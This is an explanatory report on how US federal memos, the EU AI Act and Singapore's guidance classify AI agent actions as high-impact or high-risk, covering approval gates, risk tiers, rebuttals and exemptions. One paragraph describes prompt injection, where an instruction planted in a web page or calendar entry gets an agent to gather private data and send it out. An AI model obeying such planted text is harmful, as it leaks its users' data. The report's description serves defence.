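# Legal, regulatory and safety triggers for treating an AI agent's actions as high-impact

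## Agent actions, triggers and risk tiers

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose steps towards a goal and tools to carry them out. A language model on its own takes in and produces text. The tools connect it to other systems, such as a mailbox, a customer database or a payment service. Companies use agents to answer customers, change records, install code and move money. Most of this work is routine, but some can legally bind the company, breach a regulation or injure someone. Regulators and firms try to identify these high-impact actions in advance so that they get stricter controls.

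The rules below come mostly from the United States, the European Union and Singapore. US federal policy defines certain uses of AI as "high-impact", the EU's AI Act has a legal category for "high-risk" AI systems, and Singapore has issued guidance for companies that deploy agents.

### How an agent acts

A language model's output changes the outside world only when other software acts on it. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes how this happens. A developer gives the model a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. When a task calls for a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each argument. The developer's code runs the requested operation and returns the result to the model, though the model's provider runs the code for a few tools, such as web search. This loop repeats until the model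 gives a final answer or stops for another reason. An action is one use of a tool within the loop.

The code that runs the operation needs permission, which the company grants through credentials such as a login, an access key or a role in its systems. A mail server or government portal then receives the email or filing under the company's name, as it would if an employee had sent it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises that each agent have its own identity, tied to someone accountable for it, and that nobody give an agent more authority than they hold themselves. Even within that limit, an agent may have a lot of authority, since an employee who is allowed to file a return can pass that power on to it.

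Suppose a bank has overcharged a customer. Its agent drafts a letter admitting the error, emails it to the customer, and files a copy with the bank's regulator. The same model requests all three actions, and the letter's wording stays the same. Anyone on the team can delete the draft. The bank can send a correction after the email, but the customer already has a written admission. The filing enters an official record, and if it contains a mistake, the bank has misinformed the regulator.

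*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is a working draft that proposes a common vocabulary for agents in finance. It sorts actions into twelve classes, mainly by reversibility, meaning how far, how fast and at what cost someone can undo them. It grades drafting as fully reversible, external communication as hard to reverse, and a regulatory filing as "irreversible, with legal effect". Companies do submit corrections to filings, but a correction leaves the first version on the record and does not cancel any duty that version triggered.

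### Model, system and action

People apply risk labels to models, deployed systems and single actions, and often switch between these without noticing. A label on a model describes what it can do wherever it is installed. That is useful for judging, for example, whether a model could help an attacker, but not for distinguishing between drafting the bank's letter and filing it, because the same model does both.

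A system label covers the model and everything the company has built around it. Hsu and colleagues include the model version, surrounding software, tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner in their assessment. They treat an agent with read-only access in a sealed test environment as a different risk from the same product with credentials for live systems. The EU's high-risk category also applies at the system level, since it depends on a system's intended purpose. System labels suit decisions that a company makes once and revisits when something changes, such as whether to launch, who is responsible and how much testing to require.

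They suit an agent's daily work less well, because one agent can take both harmless and high-impact actions. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business-software company, assigned its internal IT requests to a single agent. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60 percent of requests, including password resets and status inquiries, were rated low-severity and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, such as corrections to the chart of accounts, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything runs. Dayos does not let the agent handle the last 10 percent, which covers production deployments, security changes and changes to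 permissions.

If Dayos gave its whole agent a single risk label based on the riskiest tickets, engineers would have to approve routine password resets. A label based on typical tickets would let security changes run without review. Sorting by ticket type still leaves unclear boundaries. Dayos puts "access requests" in its lowest tier and "permission modifications" in its highest, but granting someone access changes their permissions, so somebody had to decide which changes belong in each category.

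*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of agents that run on small language models, assigns risk tiers to individual calls, meaning the tool plus the arguments in the request. A delete command with a narrow filter can be in a different tier from the same command with no filter. Two calls to the same email tool can also differ in tier if one sends a lunch invitation and the other accepts a supplier's offer.

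Classifying each call separately can miss risks that arise from a combination of calls. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the main open standard for connecting agents to tools, points out that a tool for searching emails is neither safe nor dangerous until one knows what else the agent can do. If an agent can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out, an attacker can plant an instruction in a web page or calendar entry that gets the agent to collect the private data and send it out. Each step may look harmless on its own. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar problem in groups of agents. One agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, so together they carry out an action that no single agent performs. Whoever classifies actions therefore needs to know what happened earlier in the session as well as what the next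 call contains.

### Triggers, scored factors and approval gates

A trigger is a fact about an action that by itself requires stricter treatment. A scored factor is a property that the company grades and considers only together with others. The company uses both to assign an action or a whole agent to a risk tier, which determines the controls it needs. The strictest tier usually requires an approval gate, where the agent must stop until an authorised person accepts or rejects the proposed action.

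*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common three-tier arrangement. Routine, reversible actions run immediately and are logged. For medium-risk actions, the user is notified and has a short time, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel. High-risk, irreversible or costly actions wait for approval. The bank's filing clearly belongs in the top tier. The email probably does too, since IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions for which a company might require approval. The draft is harder to place. Anyone on the team can delete it, which suggests the bottom tier, but the guide's example of a medium-risk action is saving an email to the user's drafts folder.

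When a company is deciding whether to use an agent at all, Singapore's IMDA asks it to consider matters of degree, such as access to sensitive data, the range of actions available and the complexity of the task. For deciding where a human must approve, IMDA instead lists kinds of action, including "actions that may trigger liability" and final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law.

Legal effect is a common trigger because it is close to all-or-nothing. A company has either accepted an offer or it has not, and a promise of $200 binds it as firmly as a promise of $2 million. The consequences also come from outside the company, so it cannot reduce them by giving them a low weight in its own risk assessment.

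Another reason is that an average can hide a serious risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) grades an agent from 1 to 3 on dimensions that include autonomy, scope of decisions, links between actions, scale of harm and reversibility. On these five dimensions, the bank's filing would get four grades of 1, because a person supervises it, it concerns one task, it stands alone and it affects one customer. It would get a 3 for reversibility, because it can't be undone. The plain average would be 1.4, near the bottom of the scale, even though the filing could put the bank in breach of its duties. Hsu and colleagues guard against this in their own scheme, where failing one safety requirement blocks an agent's approval however well it performs on average.

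Physical danger gets the same treatment for a similar reason, since an injury to even one person can be serious. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's models, lists moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory among the riskier tasks. This task involves no payment or personal data and may affect only one room, so a score based on amount, scale and sensitivity would rank it below a marketing email.

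Those three properties have no natural cut-off, so grading suits them better than a single threshold. A $5,000 payment is trivial for a bank but serious for a corner shop, and a customer's postcode is less sensitive than a diagnosis but still personal. Hsu and colleagues record data sensitivity and the number of people affected as modifiers beside an agent's main classification, and note that sensitive data can make even a read-only agent considerably riskier.

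But the division is a convention, and companies change which side a fact falls on. An amount becomes a trigger when a company sets a limit, as in IMDA's example of an agent that needs approval for payments above a predefined sum. Legal effect is also hard to define precisely. Almost any business email could become evidence in a dispute, so a trigger worded as "has legal significance" would stop nearly all of them.

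*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insurance for agents, applies reversibility before any other factor, with default values of 0 for reading, 0.80 for sending an external message and 0.90 for a committed payment. A zero for reading makes sense for an insurer that counts changes to outside systems, but less sense in a hospital, where opening the wrong patient's record may already be a breach.

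### How common consequential actions are

Large companies now use agents widely. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June. At firms with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 percent of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller firms the share stayed at 22 percent. However, McKinsey's respondents are not typical of business as a whole. Nearly nine in ten reported regular use of some form of AI, whereas *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper with nationally representative data, reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026.

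The Anthropic study is the most direct evidence of what agents do in practice. Its researchers had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the traffic of the company's outside customers. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 percent appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true level of oversight is probably lower.

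The 0.8 percent figure is a share of calls, so a coding agent that edits a file 400 times counts 400 times and an agent that submits one tax return counts once. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample. The share of agents able to do something irreversible could be far higher than the share of calls that do it. The data come from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and the researchers could not always tell a real transaction from a simulated one. Irreversibility is also only a rough proxy for impact. Retrieving patients' medical records changes nothing, yet it averaged 4.4 on the study's ten-point risk scale, compared with 3.6 for installing fixes in live web applications.

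*How are AI Agents used?*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined 177,436 publicly released agent tools. Over the 16 months to February 2026, tools that change something, rather than read or analyse, rose from 24 to 65 percent of monthly downloads. The number of published packages of tools that can make payments grew from 46 to more than 1,200 in the year to January 2026. A download shows that a developer installed a tool, but not that an agent used it to move money.

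Companies may be becoming less willing to let agents act without review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey of organisations with autonomous agents. Of the respondents, 56 percent allowed some changes to live systems on automated checks alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75 percent in July. A drop that large in one month may be partly due to who responded.

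### Marking too few actions, or too many

If a company marks too few actions as high-impact, harmful ones go ahead without review. The bank's mistaken filing reaches the regulator, and the bank may not learn of the mistake until the regulator replies. If the company marks too many, work slows down and reviewers then become less careful. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls this approval fatigue, in which users click "approve" by reflex. IMDA gives a similar warning and considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. A reviewer with approval fatigue can let the same mistaken filing through, and the record will show that a person approved it.

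By Anthropic's figure, about 8 of every 1,000 calls would be irreversible. Requiring approval for every call would produce 1,000 requests, while a rule that stopped only the irreversible calls would produce about 8. A rule that caught all 8 but also wrongly stopped one in twenty of the other calls would produce about 58 requests, and roughly one in seven of them would involve an irreversible action.

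In Model Context Protocol, a tool's maker can label it as read-only or destructive, and the program running the agent can use the label to decide whether to ask for confirmation. By default, a tool without labels counts as potentially destructive. Many makers leave the labels out, so users would see many needless prompts if every program followed this default strictly, but not every program does. Labels can also be false, so programs following the standard should distrust them unless they trust the source.

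People disagree about how much human approval agents should need. Anthropic argues against requiring a human to approve every action, saying this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It cites data from Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to monitor the agent's work instead of approving each action. However, Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in lighter rules, and mistakes are easier to catch in programming because people can test code before they release it.

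In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the agencies want organisations to keep meaningful human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions and to prioritise reversibility over efficiency. This is compatible with Anthropic's objection, which is to requiring approval for every action. Someone can watch a password reset and correct the result afterwards, but interrupting the bank's filing helps only before the call runs.

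## The United States government's test for high-impact AI

Since April 2025, US federal agencies have had a written test for deciding which of their own uses of AI need the strictest controls. The test is in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memo M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It replaced a 2024 memo that had separated "rights-impacting" from "safety-impacting" AI. OMB merged these into a single "high-impact" category, according to *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, from the think tank Brookings.

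The definition has two parts. The AI's output must be "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of six interests:

- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- their access to critical government resources or services
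- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

The effect can be legal, material, binding or significant; it doesn't have to be all four. "Legal" and "binding" work like yes-or-no tests, but "material" and "significant" are matters of degree. OMB sets no threshold for them, so an official has to judge how large the effect is.

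The test applies to a use of AI, which is narrower than a whole agent and broader than a single tool call. OMB's memo tells agencies to look at the AI's specific output, and its requirements cover the functions that rely on AI, not the entire information system. If a benefits agency uses one agent to answer questions about opening hours and to decide whether claimants stay eligible, it could declare only the eligibility decisions high-impact. The memo does not cover AI inside national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its risk practices.

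### Presumed high-impact uses

OMB also lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. Several concern physical danger:

- safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, emergency services, food safety mechanisms and traffic control
- movements of robots, vehicles or industrial equipment that could seriously injure someone
- the transport, design or use of hazardous chemicals and biological agents
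- the design, construction or testing of equipment and public infrastructure whose failure would endanger people

In healthcare, the list includes diagnosis, treatment and the control of health-insurance costs. Other entries concern people's dealings with the state, such as law enforcement, immigration, benefits and federal employment. The list also includes translation if the response is legally binding or the conversation directly informs an agency's decision.

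An agency can rebut the presumption in writing. An appropriate official explains in a document why the use does not meet the definition and sends it to the agency's chief AI officer, who must show it to OMB on request and can reverse the conclusion at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and the reasons for it.

The list's wording makes the presumption of high impact easier to rebut than it sounds. OMB applies the presumption to listed uses where the AI serves as a principal basis for an agency's decision or action. Read literally, this presumes only that the effect is serious enough, so the agency must still judge whether the AI's output is a principal basis.

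### What the label requires

An agency may still use high-impact AI, but it must follow seven minimum practices. It has to test the AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance and harm afterwards, train the operators, and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the impact assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all these steps. They must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

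None of the seven practices requires a person to approve each action. OMB asks for a fail-safe where practicable, and accepts that an automatic safety mechanism may have to act before anyone could approve it. A federal AI agent in the strictest class could therefore act without waiting for human approval, if the agency had arranged other suitable oversight.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable, and people must be able to opt in or out where possible.

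The chief AI officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular system by finding in writing that following them would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver each year and report it to OMB within 30 days. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the April deadline and identified one waiver in use, at the Department of Energy, for a document-search tool that the department had classed as not high-impact anyway. A successful rebuttal removes all seven practices at once and needs no annual renewal, which may explain why agencies seldom ask for waivers.

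### Screening résumés for federal jobs

The most detailed official reading of "a principal basis" appears in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, issued on 27 August 2026 by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy. OPM wanted agencies to use more AI. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that hiring took 87 days on average and that agencies were being "overly cautious" in assuming any AI used in hiring was high-impact.

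OPM looks at what actually justifies the decision, an inquiry it calls "functional, not formal". If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision, and the output is generally not a principal basis. But an output can be a principal basis "even where a human formally approves the result".

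Résumé screening is presumed to be high-impact because OMB's list of such uses includes pre-employment screening. Suppose 400 people apply for a post and an AI tool finds that 250 of them lack the minimum qualifications. The tool shows which lines of each application bear on the requirements. An official reads those lines with the rest of the file, makes the decision and cites the applicant's documents as the reason. OPM would typically not regard this use as high-impact, as long as the official would have reached the same result from the documents alone.

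In another office, the official gets a list of 250 names and approves the rejections without opening the files. This office must treat the use as high-impact, even if the tool and its output are identical. The same applies if the official writes a reason for each rejection that only restates the tool's.

Similarly, a score can stay outside the high-impact category if an official can trace it to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and so check how the tool produced it. If nobody can trace it, OPM considers the score itself the likely basis of the decision, even when a human certifies it.

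Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to score job candidates in January 2026. ICE labelled the tool high-impact but had not finished the testing or the impact assessment, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. By July, ICE had retired it. A few months before the tool's listed start date, an ICE résumé scanner wrongly classified applicants with no police background as experienced officers. Many of them went to field offices without proper training, according to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, which cites NBC News. It is unclear whether the scanner was the same tool.

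At five minutes per file, independent review of the 400 applications would take one official about 33 hours. OPM is not entirely clear about how much of this review it expects. It wants officials to consider "the entirety of the package", but it also lets agencies establish a tool's accuracy by sampling, to a standard that supports "the official's reliance". An agency in a hurry could take that as permission to check some files and trust the summaries for the rest. Staff shortages make this more tempting. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

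### Agents that act without a person in between

OPM's exception depends on an official justifying the decision separately from the AI's output. If an agent rejects the 250 applicants itself, by changing their status in the hiring system and emailing them, no official has done this. The agent's output is plainly the basis of its action, so the only remaining question is how serious the effect is. The exception therefore rarely applies to agents that act, though it suits agents that draft, search and summarise.

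Some agents that take actions still fall outside the definition. An agent that resets an ordinary office password has no significant effect on any of the six interests. If an official has read the files and decided on the rejections, an agent that sends the emails is only carrying out the official's decision.

An approval gate brings an agent within OPM's exception only if the approver does the independent review. Someone who clicks "approve" on a request to reject 250 applicants without reviewing the applications has given only a formal sign-off, and approval fatigue makes this more likely. Even careful review matters less under the EU's high-risk category, which is based on the system's purpose.

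An agent can also cause harm by doing nothing. OMB's description of AI risk includes an application that "silently declines to take an action". For example, a screening agent that never forwards a qualified applicant's file affects that person's access to employment, and the official reviewing the forwarded files would not know.

Agencies do not apply the distinction consistently. The Department of Veterans Affairs classifies as high-impact an anomaly-detection tool with automated enforcement, as expected for a system that acts. But it gives the same label to a tool that summarises clinical data, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

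In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services labelled an agentic system that processes information about children separated from their parents as safety-impacting. In 2025, it rebutted the presumption that the system was high-impact on the ground that the tool only extracts data from notices, as FedScoop reported in *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. The tool is also meant to show staff when required information about a parent is missing, so if it overlooks a gap, staff might not follow up.

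### How many uses agencies declare, and the objection to rebuttals

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 federal uses of AI, and agencies declared 445 of them, or 12.3 percent, high-impact. In 2024, under the previous labels, the figure was 351 uses, or 16.5 percent, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and includes pilots, planned uses and retired ones.

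Agencies separately listed 110 uses as "presumed high-impact" but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They therefore rebutted about one presumption in five, or more if some of the 445 uses declared high-impact were not on the presumed list.

The share of AI uses declared high-impact varies widely between agencies. Veterans Affairs declared 215 of its 367 uses high-impact, while Health and Human Services declared two of its 447. NASA declared one of 425 and explained that most of its uses are in research and development. The Small Business Administration identified none, and in September 2026 its inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

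Critics say that agencies can avoid the safeguards by writing justifications. Quinn Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, told FedScoop that the health department appeared to be using "a principal basis" as a workaround, with justifications only two sentences long. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries made a related objection to the hiring memo, saying that an AI tool can assess a candidate, write a summary and recommend an outcome, and so probably influence the decision, yet still escape the minimum practices. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, argues that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

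OMB's wording gives the critics some support. It refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one. An official who relies on both a résumé and an AI summary of it may have two principal bases, yet OPM treats the official's independent review as enough to exclude the summary from the definition.

OPM says that paperwork alone cannot rebut the presumption. The documented facts of the workflow must show that the official's judgment, not the AI's output, justified the decision. A two-sentence statement that a tool only supports decisions would not meet this standard. OPM's model form also commits the agency to revisit the determination if tests or audits show that the review is not working as described. But OPM's memo covers only hiring, and its assessments are not official OMB determinations. Agencies still judge their own cases, and the memo gives a rejected applicant no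 right to enforce it. OPM plans to include AI-assisted steps in its oversight of agencies' hiring, which would add some outside checking.

The record so far is mixed. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85 percent of those with the old risk labels kept a high-impact label. Agencies upgraded eight uses and downgraded 32, more than half of them because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Some downgrades look reasonable. The Department of Energy, for example, removed the label from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant.

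Other decisions are harder to defend. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no reason and deleted the safeguards it had recorded, as FedScoop found in *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. ICE reclassified a licence-plate tool as a pilot, although it had been in operation since September 2025.

Labeling a use high-impact does not guarantee that the required safeguards are in place either. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk controls. Agencies supplied some of the missing information around the April deadline and afterwards. Veterans Affairs, for instance, completed the relevant fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses.

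### Private companies and contractors

M-25-21 governs only agencies' use of AI, so it does not bind private firms. It can affect contractors indirectly, because it covers AI that others develop or use on an agency's behalf. A companion memo, M-25-22, applies to contracts that agencies award or renew after 1 October 2025. Under that memo, agencies should consider how likely high-impact uses are when they plan a purchase, and should secure continuing rights to test and monitor what they buy, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025). A contractor may therefore have to support the agency's testing, but it does not have to apply the federal high-impact test to agents in its own business.

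*Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, suggests that private companies could draw on the federal safeguards. There is little public evidence that companies have adopted the federal definition of high-impact AI to classify their own agents.

A company that copied the definition unchanged would miss some serious actions. The six interests cover affected people and organisations, the public and important assets, but they do not specifically include the legal position of the organisation running the agent. An agent that accepts a supplier's offer may commit its company to spending millions of dollars without affecting anyone's rights, safety or access to services. A company would therefore need to add its own trigger for actions that legally bind it. The definition also omits reversibility, which companies such as Dayos use to sort their agents'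 work.

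## The European Union's high-risk category applied to agents

The US test covers only federal agencies, but the EU's AI Act also binds private companies that develop AI systems ("providers") or use them in their work ("deployers"). The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties for "high-risk" systems. Lighter transparency duties apply to some other systems, and the rest pose minimal or no risk, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*.

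An AI system can enter the high-risk category by two routes. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Article 6(2) covers AI systems for particular uses listed in Annex III. An ordinary office agent is not part of a regulated product, so it can enter only by the second route. Annex III groups its uses into eight areas:

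- biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment, including the management of workers and access to self-employment
- essential private and public services, such as credit, health insurance and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and democratic processes

Annex III lists only certain uses within each of these areas, so an agent can work in one without being high-risk. In employment, the listed uses include choosing whom to hire, promote or dismiss and monitoring how people perform. Answering new employees' questions about company policy is not a listed use. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can add a use that poses at least as much risk as those already on it, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

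The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The Commission considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models broad enough to cover them, according to its guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* When a company builds an agent on another firm's language model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's maker has duties for the model, while the company that built the agent must determine whether the agent is high-risk.

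The most detailed guide to that question is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. It has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. There was no sign of one by 24 November, when Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported on a newer Commission draft, a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably start from them.

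### Intended purpose

A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider has to assess whether the system is high-risk before launching it. An agent sold only for reconciling invoices is not high-risk merely because a customer could ask it to score job applicants, even if the provider could have foreseen that use.

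Many agents have no single purpose, such as an assistant that reads email, edits spreadsheets and fills in forms for any department. If the vendor presents such a product as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the product's purpose, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding recruitment use in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's website shows the agent shortlisting candidates.

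*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this "much-needed clarity" because it had been uncertain whether authorities could consider how customers use an agent as well as the provider's stated purpose. Under the draft, authorities can use a provider's own marketing to reject its disclaimer, but it is less clear what happens when a provider consistently excludes recruitment and knows that customers use the agent for it anyway.

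Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. If a retailer buys an office agent whose vendor has consistently ruled out recruitment, and then instructs it to rank job applicants, the retailer would be responsible for duties such as risk management and technical documentation, although it did not build the agent and may know little about its model. A company can also become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or by substantially modifying one. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these situations.

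### Human involvement and the four exemptions

An agent stays in the high-risk category after an approval gate is added, because its purpose hasn't changed. The Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk classification, not a way to avoid it. In recruitment, an AI system can be high-risk without making the final decision if it appreciably influences that decision, for example by producing a shortlist.

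A résumé-screening tool would probably be high-risk in the EU, however carefully someone checked its output, because it compares applicants with the selection criteria. In US federal hiring, an official's independent review can keep the same tool out of the high-impact category.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose purpose is on the Annex III list. A provider can claim an exemption if the system is meant to do one of the following:

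- **Perform a narrow procedural task.** A system may sort school applications by the year group applied for, or detect duplicate documents.
- **Improve work that a person has already finished.** It may flag contradictions in a completed report, but not reach a substantially different conclusion.
- **Detect patterns in past human decisions.** It may point out that a teacher's latest marks depart from earlier ones, but not replace those marks without proper human review.
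- **Prepare for an assessment.** It may index files or find the legal provisions that an official will need.

A system is exempt if it meets any one of these conditions, and the provider does not also have to show that it poses no significant risk. But the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Above all, an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

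Small changes to a system can decide whether it counts as high-risk. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool scans visa applications and sorts the documents into fixed folders, such as identity papers and travel plans. It can be exempt as long as it does not hide documents or label any of them "less useful". A tool that gives a benefits officer the relevant legislation only prepares for the assessment, but one that recommends a result in the claimant's case plays too large a part in the decision to be exempt.

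Human involvement can matter at this stage only as evidence of what the system does. If a caseworker makes the whole assessment and the agent fetches documents, the caseworker's role helps show that the agent's task is preparatory. A provider cannot get the exemption by having the agent make the assessment and requiring a caseworker to confirm it.

A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. Predicting how well someone will do a job is profiling, but grouping people by age or height is not necessarily. The rule protects staff as well as applicants. A system that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions could qualify for the third exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

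Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, much as US agencies decide whether to rebut a presumption. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database before launch. Regulators can ask for the assessment at any time, overrule it and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### Three agents for recruitment

Suppose a retailer receives 400 applications and wants to interview 20 people. It builds and uses three agents, which makes it both their provider and their deployer. The first collects the applications, extracts each person's education and past jobs, and stores them in a searchable database. The second scores and ranks the applicants. The third emails rejections to the 380 people not selected.

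Judged separately, only the second agent, which ranks candidates, is clearly high-risk. The Commission's examples of exempt systems include one that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search, which is nearly what the first agent does. Its examples of high-risk systems include a tool that names the "top 5 candidates", even though recruiters are free to overrule it. The ranking agent does the same. It also judges people's suitability from their personal data, so it is probably profiling them, which would rule out any exemption.

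The third agent is harder to classify. The Commission exempts a system that acknowledges applications by email, because an acknowledgement does not affect anyone's chances. It gives no example of a system that sends rejections. If a recruiter has already decided whom to reject, the agent only delivers the decision, so the exemption for narrow procedural tasks seems to apply. If the agent itself rejects everyone ranked below twentieth, it is filtering applications, a use listed in Annex III.

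When the retailer connects the three agents, the whole arrangement becomes high-risk, and the first and third agents lose any exemption they had on their own. The Commission treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and it explicitly applies this rule to agents that work through linked actions. The first agent supplies the data for the ranking, and the ranking determines who receives the third agent's email. The result is the same even if a recruiter approves the ranking before the emails go out.

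The rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the high-risk label by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that a part can stay outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable, is strictly procedural or preparatory, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. An agent that books interview times for the 20 people a recruiter has chosen could meet this standard. The CV database could too, if recruiters searched it by hand and no ranking agent used it.

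The draft is not entirely consistent about when AI systems that are part of an interconnected agentic system lose the exemptions. One passage, read literally, denies the exemptions to all of them. Another limits the rule to linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose. The second reading is more plausible, since under the first an interview-scheduling agent could become high-risk because it shares a platform with an agent that orders stationery.

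If the retailer had bought the agents from three vendors, two of the vendors might have sold it exempt products. By connecting these products to the ranking agent, the retailer would create a high-risk system that none of the vendors had designed as a whole. The retailer would probably become the provider of that system, although the draft does not discuss this case.

### Duties and dates

Articles 9 to 17 of the Act contain most of the provider's duties. A provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. It must keep automatic logs, and deployers must generally retain those under their control for at least six months, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide for developers. The provider must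 keep monitoring the system after launch. Certain deployers must assess its effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and Uuk reports that they will have to send the results to a regulator.

The label covers the retailer's whole recruitment system, so these duties extend to the agent that only collects CVs. However, the retailer cannot tell from the label which actions should wait for approval. AAIF suggests requiring human approval before any action that could affect a person's rights, money, employment or access to a service. Under that rule, the rejection emails would wait for a recruiter's approval, but the database entries would not.

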